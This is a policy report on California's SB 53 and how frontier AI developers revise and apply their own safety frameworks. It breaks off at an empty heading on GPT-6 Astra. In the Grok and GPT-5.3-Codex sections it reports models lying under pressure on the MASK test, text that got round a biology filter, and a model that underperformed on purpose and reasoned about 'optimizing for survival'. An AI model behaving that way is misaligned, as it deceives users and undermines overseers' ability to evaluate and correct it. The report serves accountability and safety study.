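The report finds three gaps in how California does this. The state needs more capacity to evaluate models. It needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. And it needs a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would fully automate AI research and might improve very rapidly as a result.

The first gap is the most serious for disclosure. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the right to test a company's models or inspect its records. The office's staff can compare a company's summaries with one another, but they can't tell from a summary whether the company ran a test properly, so for now California mostly has to trust what companies report.

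Three of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Carnegie says all three finished their work on the report before moving.

### Who should write the standards

Ball favours non-prescriptive rules, under which a company must have a safety policy and follow it but can decide what the policy says. John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might now require tests that every new model passes.

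The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, objects that under SB 53 companies write the standards by which the state judges them. The law's text supports this. A company that promises 20 days of outside testing and allows only ten has broken its framework and risks a fine, while a company that promises outside testing "where appropriate" could allow none and have a good defence. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, although a very vague framework might fail to describe the company's approach as the law requires.

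Ball's argument is strongest for technical methods, such as how to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It is much weaker for matters that don't change with each model. A minimum period for outside testing would not soon become obsolete, nor would a rule letting the state see redacted passages. The EU Code shows that a regulator can set some minimum expectations while leaving companies to choose most of their methods.

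### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the state what a company's documents leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

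Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must provide monthly updates on any investigation. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that retaliation more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The criticism is mainly about who gets this protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. One amendment removed contractors, who may have useful evidence because AI companies often hire outside firms to test models or label data.

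"Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection given to employees who report lawbreaking. As Kodama and Chen explain, an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, including an engineer outside the safety team who sees the company break its own framework. But if the engineer discovers a serious danger that the framework doesn't address, the company may not have broken any law, and the engineer isn't a covered employee under SB 53, so neither law clearly applies. A vague framework thus makes it harder for most employees to report a danger safely and for the state to fine the company. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

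Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against "any person" who learns about systemic risks through work for the company and gives that information to the authorities. That wording seems to include contractors. Since August 2026, people whose employment contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive.

### Federal pre-emption

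Congress could override all three state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2025 Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

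Congress now looks less likely to pre-empt state AI laws. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a December 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin says people in Washington tell him pre-emption is "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets. He expects supporters to struggle for votes after that too, because of public anger about AI. Wiblin campaigns for stricter rules and doesn't name his sources, but the election results support him. Another of his episodes, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 250 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill to override state laws would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans couldn't pass one alone.

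The new Congress might instead add federal rules. Wiblin sees signs of support in both parties for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress. He thinks such measures might get the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can already let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least as strict.

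Court challenges are a greater threat to the state laws. Developers could argue that these laws compel speech or regulate business outside the state. A federal appeals court is already considering the compelled-speech argument in xAI's case against AB 2013, and a broad ruling for xAI could also weaken SB 53.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

California may soon rely less on companies' own standards. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), his office largely accepts the Midas Project's objection, saying that the state should set baseline standards, "not companies themselves".

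Licensed independent evaluators would check compliance throughout a model's development and give the state their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. A company would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt. It would also have to disclose how much computing power it uses to automate AI research, and the state could cap that amount.

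The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

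None of this is law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the Legislature was due to return on 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Wiblin points out that Becerra's welcome of the report mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdowns, but not the cap on automated research.

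A bill passed in the normal way in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but they might have to weaken the bill to keep all their members' votes. Becerra could also call a special session. A bill passed there would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

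## How developers revise their safety frameworks

SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking one. But a developer can revise a promise it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can judge the revision only if they know what the developer promised before and what it changed.

### What the frameworks promise

Many commitments in safety frameworks are conditional. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's framework, in which a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. All twelve frameworks in the survey include safeguards for deployed models, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve developers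 expect to update their frameworks.

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states how much risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for a firm promise, and combined the scores using weights they chose.

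The table gives the scores of five leading developers. The last row is for an imaginary framework that matches the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
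| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

G42, an Emirati company, came third overall with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that they call aspirational. But a hypothetical framework made up only of provisions that at least one company has already adopted would score three times the median. The gap is widest for governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, although other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

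None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" without defining them. Nine scored zero on searching for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. These promises are often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has kept them.

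The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company can score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well while ignoring its own framework. Detailed writing also helps a company's score. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, after describing its infrastructure over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

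### Counting unannounced changes

Two companies revised their frameworks during SaferAI's research, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside testers would examine its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

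In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often developers disclose such changes. Developers usually publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A silent revision is a material change that this account doesn't identify. Zhu studied the same twelve developers, only seven of which had revised their frameworks. One of these, xAI, had published no account of any of its four revisions.

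Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, matching each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recording any additions. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment without changing its strength is not.

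Zhu then judged whether the developer's account would tell a reader about each material change:

- Meta announced a change in 2026. Its old framework said "Do not release" for high-risk models, while the new one allows release with sufficient safeguards, and Meta listed this in its changelog.
- Microsoft partly announced a change. It used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction.
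- OpenAI made a silent change. It had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. The next version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions this.

The study reports two rates. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

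lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its safety framework with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they do not (the lenient rate).

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
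|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
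| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Someone who read only the developers' accounts would therefore learn of just over a third of the material changes. For another third, they would know roughly where the change was but not what it was. Anthropic's two revisions contain 42% of all the changes, but they don't account for the result, because the simple average of the eight strict rates is 66%.

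The unit of counting affects the rates more. Zhu also counted by section of a framework instead of by single commitment, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it. Counted this way, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20%.

Longer explanations didn't lower the strict rate much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words, three times as long as any other, yet it has a higher strict rate than OpenAI's list of twelve items. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

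A redline is a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of the eight revisions that Zhu lists. The study traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline shows all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identify only three. Anthropic's page of current and past versions has no redline for version 3.0, the company's largest revision.

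Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file containing its first framework with an altered text that was still labelled "version 1.1", so copies downloaded a few weeks apart could contain different commitments. One edit narrowed the framework to models that exceed the abilities of existing ones, excluding models that only match them.

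### Which way the commitments moved

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve revisions. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This share leaves out 173 new commitments and would fall to 48% if they counted as strengthening. The 75% is good evidence that developers loosen old promises more often than they tighten them, but not that the frameworks became weaker as a whole. It also includes 54 commitments that Zhu classed as weakened although they became weaker in one way and stronger in another, and without them the share is 70%.

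By the strict measure, developers were silent about 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. By the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%. The two measures differ because of partly announced changes, where a developer mentioned a subject without making clear that its commitment had become weaker. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version has no number and refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

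The gap between 70% and 52% is less certain than it looks. Only 54 strengthened commitments came with an account, and OpenAI's revision had only two of these. The statistical test also treats changes within one revision as independent, which Zhu warns elsewhere in the paper overstates precision. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but in Anthropic's version 3.0 it is only two percentage points.

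Zhu was the only human who judged the changes. Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first pass and carried out all the independent checks, so they helped to assess their own developer and its competitors. In one check, two Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but agreement about whether the developer had announced them fell below the usual minimum. The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient rate, because it moved only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate dropped from 53% to 30%.

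Zhu draws no conclusions about motive. Changelog writers may be keener to describe new measures than to list ones they dropped. The study also doesn't compare AI companies with other regulated industries, so it can't show whether 64% is unusually high.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

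The company first softened this promise in October 2024. In version 2.0, it committed only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't immediately apply the safeguards for the third level. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still included a promise to pause the training of sufficiently capable models until the required security was in place.

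Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with one that depends on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay its work as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In a close race, this condition might never be met. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether it had been met, because that depends on what several companies are building in private and on Anthropic's own judgement.

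Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Some future models might help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even capable attackers couldn't cause such harm by misusing the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat. The company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it has made commitments aimed at staying in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

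In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. It will publicly grade its progress towards the goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it isn't bound to meet them. Every three to six months, it will also publish a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models, the safeguards and the overall level of risk. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. In February, Anthropic said its current models didn't yet require such a review.

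Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. The company also says that governments moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build.

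Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed a threshold could force an expensive pause, so the company had a reason to decide that no model had crossed one. Karnofsky doesn't believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones.

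Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, lists the commitments the company abandoned, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient.

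Anthropic has a good argument against an unconditional pause, but the pause promised in version 2.2 wasn't quite unconditional. That version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed similarly dangerous models without them. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals don't, "has not yet arisen". The company could have kept the old promise and used the exception if it had to.

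Karnofsky's argument is more persuasive, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has honestly judged its own model to be below a threshold. But under the new policy, a company that writes its own Risk Reports still benefits from concluding that the risk is low, and only reviewers who see the underlying evidence can correct for that.

Anthropic explained the end of its pause commitment openly and at length, but it made other, less prominent changes silently. For example, it dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it hadn't yet set thresholds.

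### A separate framework for SB 53

On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company says it wants the RSP to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and will meet other legal requirements through separate documents. In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, without SB 53's specific thresholds.

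Gallagher objects that the compliance framework is much thinner than the RSP because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If the state enforces only the compliance framework under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in the RSP without violating that framework, although a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still violate the law. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

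Having two documents could occasionally make a promise easier to enforce. Version 2.2 of the RSP described plans for independent checks of Anthropic's security, including tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 omits these plans, but the compliance framework has a shorter passage about regular testing and independent review. The newer promise is vaguer, but California may be able to enforce it. Zhu found no mention of this move in Anthropic's account of version 3.0.

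Anthropic had revised the compliance framework three times by July 2026. It lists the changes in a changelog, but the earlier texts were missing from its website when Zhu looked. In March, for example, it revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories". Without the old text, readers can't check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

### Should developers list every change?

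As Zhu explains, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days under California's SB 53 to publish the new framework and a justification, but the law doesn't define the term. Companies that sign the EU Code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

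Neither requires a list of individual changes, so a general statement such as Microsoft's "adjusting the update cadence" might be enough. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. These figures give no sign that the law reduced silence about changes, but the revisions are too few, and the companies too varied, to show that it made no difference.

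Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this requirement.

A list of the differences between two versions of a framework wouldn't give competitors or attackers anything new, because both versions are normally public. Making the list would take little work, since a company that has just rewritten its framework should know what it changed. The AI Office could also make such lists itself, because it receives every update from the companies that sign the Code.

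It is harder to settle who decides what goes on the list. A company could call a change immaterial, or label a mixed change as a strengthening. It would have good reason to, because a change it labelled a weakening could later be used against it in court. The models that checked Zhu's work largely agreed on which changes were material, which suggests that a regulator could write a workable definition.

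A redline shows every change but doesn't explain them. Even the redline of version 3.1, which had only 15 edits, didn't make clear whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened the policy. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0, would mark most of the text, and a reader would learn little from it. Requiring both a redline and a list of changes would work better, as long as developers also had to keep their old versions online.

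A list would still not stop a company from weakening its framework. Anthropic publicly announced that it was dropping its commitment to pause, and no law prevented it. The minimum standards that California's officials recommended in November 2026 would address that problem more directly, because a company could revise its promises but not go below those standards.

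## Four releases checked against the developers' own rules

A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and release a model that doesn't comply with it. The Midas Project, the campaign group that objects to companies writing their own standards, has raised or compiled such complaints about xAI, OpenAI and Google.

| Release | Date | Point in dispute | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | A dishonesty score above xAI's limit | Broken rule |
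| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Whether a "High" cyber rating requires safeguards against misalignment | Ambiguous rule |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think update | February 2026 | Whether Google needed to publish new safety tests | Tests that Google may have run but didn't publish |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Missing risk assessments, including for loss of control | Assessments that OpenAI may have made but didn't publish |

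Other complaints are about late documents. Each kind of complaint needs different evidence. Anyone can confirm a broken rule by comparing it with a published result, or a late document by comparing two dates. If a rule is ambiguous, it helps to know what the company meant when it wrote the rule. If a test result is missing, only people with access to the company's records can tell whether the test took place.

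### The White House commitments and late system cards

Evidence was also missing for an older set of promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect their weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), then looked for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

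The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, so these figures don't show that companies broke nearly half of their promises. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well and keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the signatories also build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, listing what they did to meet each part of it.

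The 2023 commitments were also narrow, because the first signatories, including Google and OpenAI, limited them to models more powerful than any then on the market. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, calling the release experimental, and published a model card some weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a system card because the model wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's reason fits the wording of the commitments, but Google's is weaker, because the company presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and the public was already using it.

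xAI was late with both its framework and a model card. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months, but it took six. It released Grok 4 in July and published the model card in August. The watchdog AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), writes that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out. A card published at launch would have let users see what xAI had tested and which safeguards it claimed to have.

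### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI (2025) included a numerical limit on dishonesty in the Risk Management Framework it published on 20 August 2025. Its condition for deploying a model was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the tester tells the model to act as a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question in a separate conversation, without the pressure. MASK counts it as a lie if the model consistently gives one answer when asked neutrally and the opposite answer to the tourist, but doesn't count evasive answers as lies.

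Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the final version of a new coding model. According to the launch announcement, xAI had "quietly released" the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic" and tested several versions on users. The card gives no scores for those versions.

AI Lab Watch compared the card with the framework and concluded that xAI had broken its own rule, which made no exception for a model's abilities or purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog, told The Information for *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI was violating the policy "and trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is only partly fair, because xAI published the score but didn't mention the limit in the card.

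xAI did explain why the score didn't worry it. The company expected people to use the model for coding and didn't expect many to use it as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was worse than Grok 4 at tasks that could help someone build a weapon or hack a computer. But elsewhere in the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of its usual tests. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own, as a coding agent does.

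xAI had a better defence that it didn't use. In a later section of the framework, xAI allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The critics don't mention this passage. It might cover a coding model, although xAI's own example is a hacking model released only to trusted parties. But in the card, xAI argued that the risk was low and didn't weigh it against any benefits. A dated record showing that xAI had applied the exception before the release would change the picture. Without one, the published documents show a broken rule.

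AI Lab Watch considers MASK almost irrelevant to the risk of losing control of a model, because the test measures whether a model will lie when someone pushes it to. A model with goals of its own might behave honestly until its developer trusted it. On this view, xAI chose a poor test, set a very lenient limit and then exceeded it. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have fined the company under it.

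### Is Grok 4.1's 49% honesty or dishonesty?

Gallagher writes that xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". This is a mistake. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 0.49 as the dishonesty rate and defines honesty as

honesty = 1 − P(lie)

where P(lie) is the share of questions on which the model lied. Its honesty rate was therefore 51%. The difference matters because an honesty rate of 49% would mean a dishonesty rate of 51%, and xAI would have broken its rule again.

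Grok 4.1 Thinking scored about one percentage point below the limit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.6 points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. The non-reasoning version scored 46%. Both did worse than Grok 4, which scored 43%. xAI says that honesty training reduced the model's rate of lying, which could be true if the model lied even more before that training, but the card doesn't give the earlier figure.

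Another xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, exceeded the limit when run without reasoning. Microsoft offers the model to its customers, and its catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 63% without reasoning and 47% with it. Later scores may not be comparable, because xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK.

The August framework also required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It isn't clear whether this limit applied when a user was trying to trick the model. Grok 4.1's question filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and almost no restricted chemistry questions. When testers added text designed to get round the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through, so these results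 don't show whether xAI stayed within the limit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework if the model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. These are forms of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

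OpenAI's critics think the requirement covers every model with a High cyber rating. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it meant the safeguards to apply only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company concedes that its wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that autonomy makes no difference, and it promises to make this clearer in future versions.

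OpenAI published the card on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The company wasn't certain the model had reached that level, but the model met the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. On one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

The card describes many safeguards against people who might misuse the model, including filters and account bans. To guard against misalignment when its own staff used the model, OpenAI relied partly on a system that reviewed that use afterward. OpenAI admits that this system can't prevent harm well enough to meet the company's own standard for a report on internal safeguards. If the critics have read the rule correctly, OpenAI's own account suggests that it didn't comply.

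The Midas Project told Fortune that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It said indirect tests had found no long-range autonomy in the model, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI says in the card that it has no robust test for this ability and no defined threshold.

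The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. But the security firm Irregular gave the model complex attacks that required planning over several stages, and it completed none.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage. The model rarely deceived people covertly, but it sometimes underperformed on purpose and sometimes reasoned about "optimizing for survival".

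OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level for hacking, so it added safeguards as a precaution. It also couldn't properly measure the model's autonomy, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards.

Earlier drafts of the framework, or instructions to staff from before this model, could show whether OpenAI had always intended the autonomy condition. Without them, its explanation is hard to believe, because the company published it in the same document that announced the model. Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it would need a proper test of autonomy to show that the condition wasn't met. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

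### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which Gallagher quotes, commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

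The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run further safety tests and that they showed the model was "safe to launch". A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

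Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of that model's predecessor. The timing makes this plausible, but the test scores can't prove it, because they compare a mode that reasons for longer with a standard model. Extra reasoning can raise a score a great deal without any change to the weights.

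The increase looks material whatever caused it, so the quoted passage of the framework seems to have required new evaluations, though it did not require Google to publish them. If Google ran the additional tests before 12 February, it kept this promise, but the public can't see the results. Google's first answer was still misleading because it suggested that the old tests were enough.

Google could settle most of the dispute by publishing the dates and results of the extra tests and identifying the model behind the update. SB 53 requires a transparency report at release, so if the update was Gemini 3.1 Pro under another name, that report was due a week before Google published the card.

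### GPT-6 Astra

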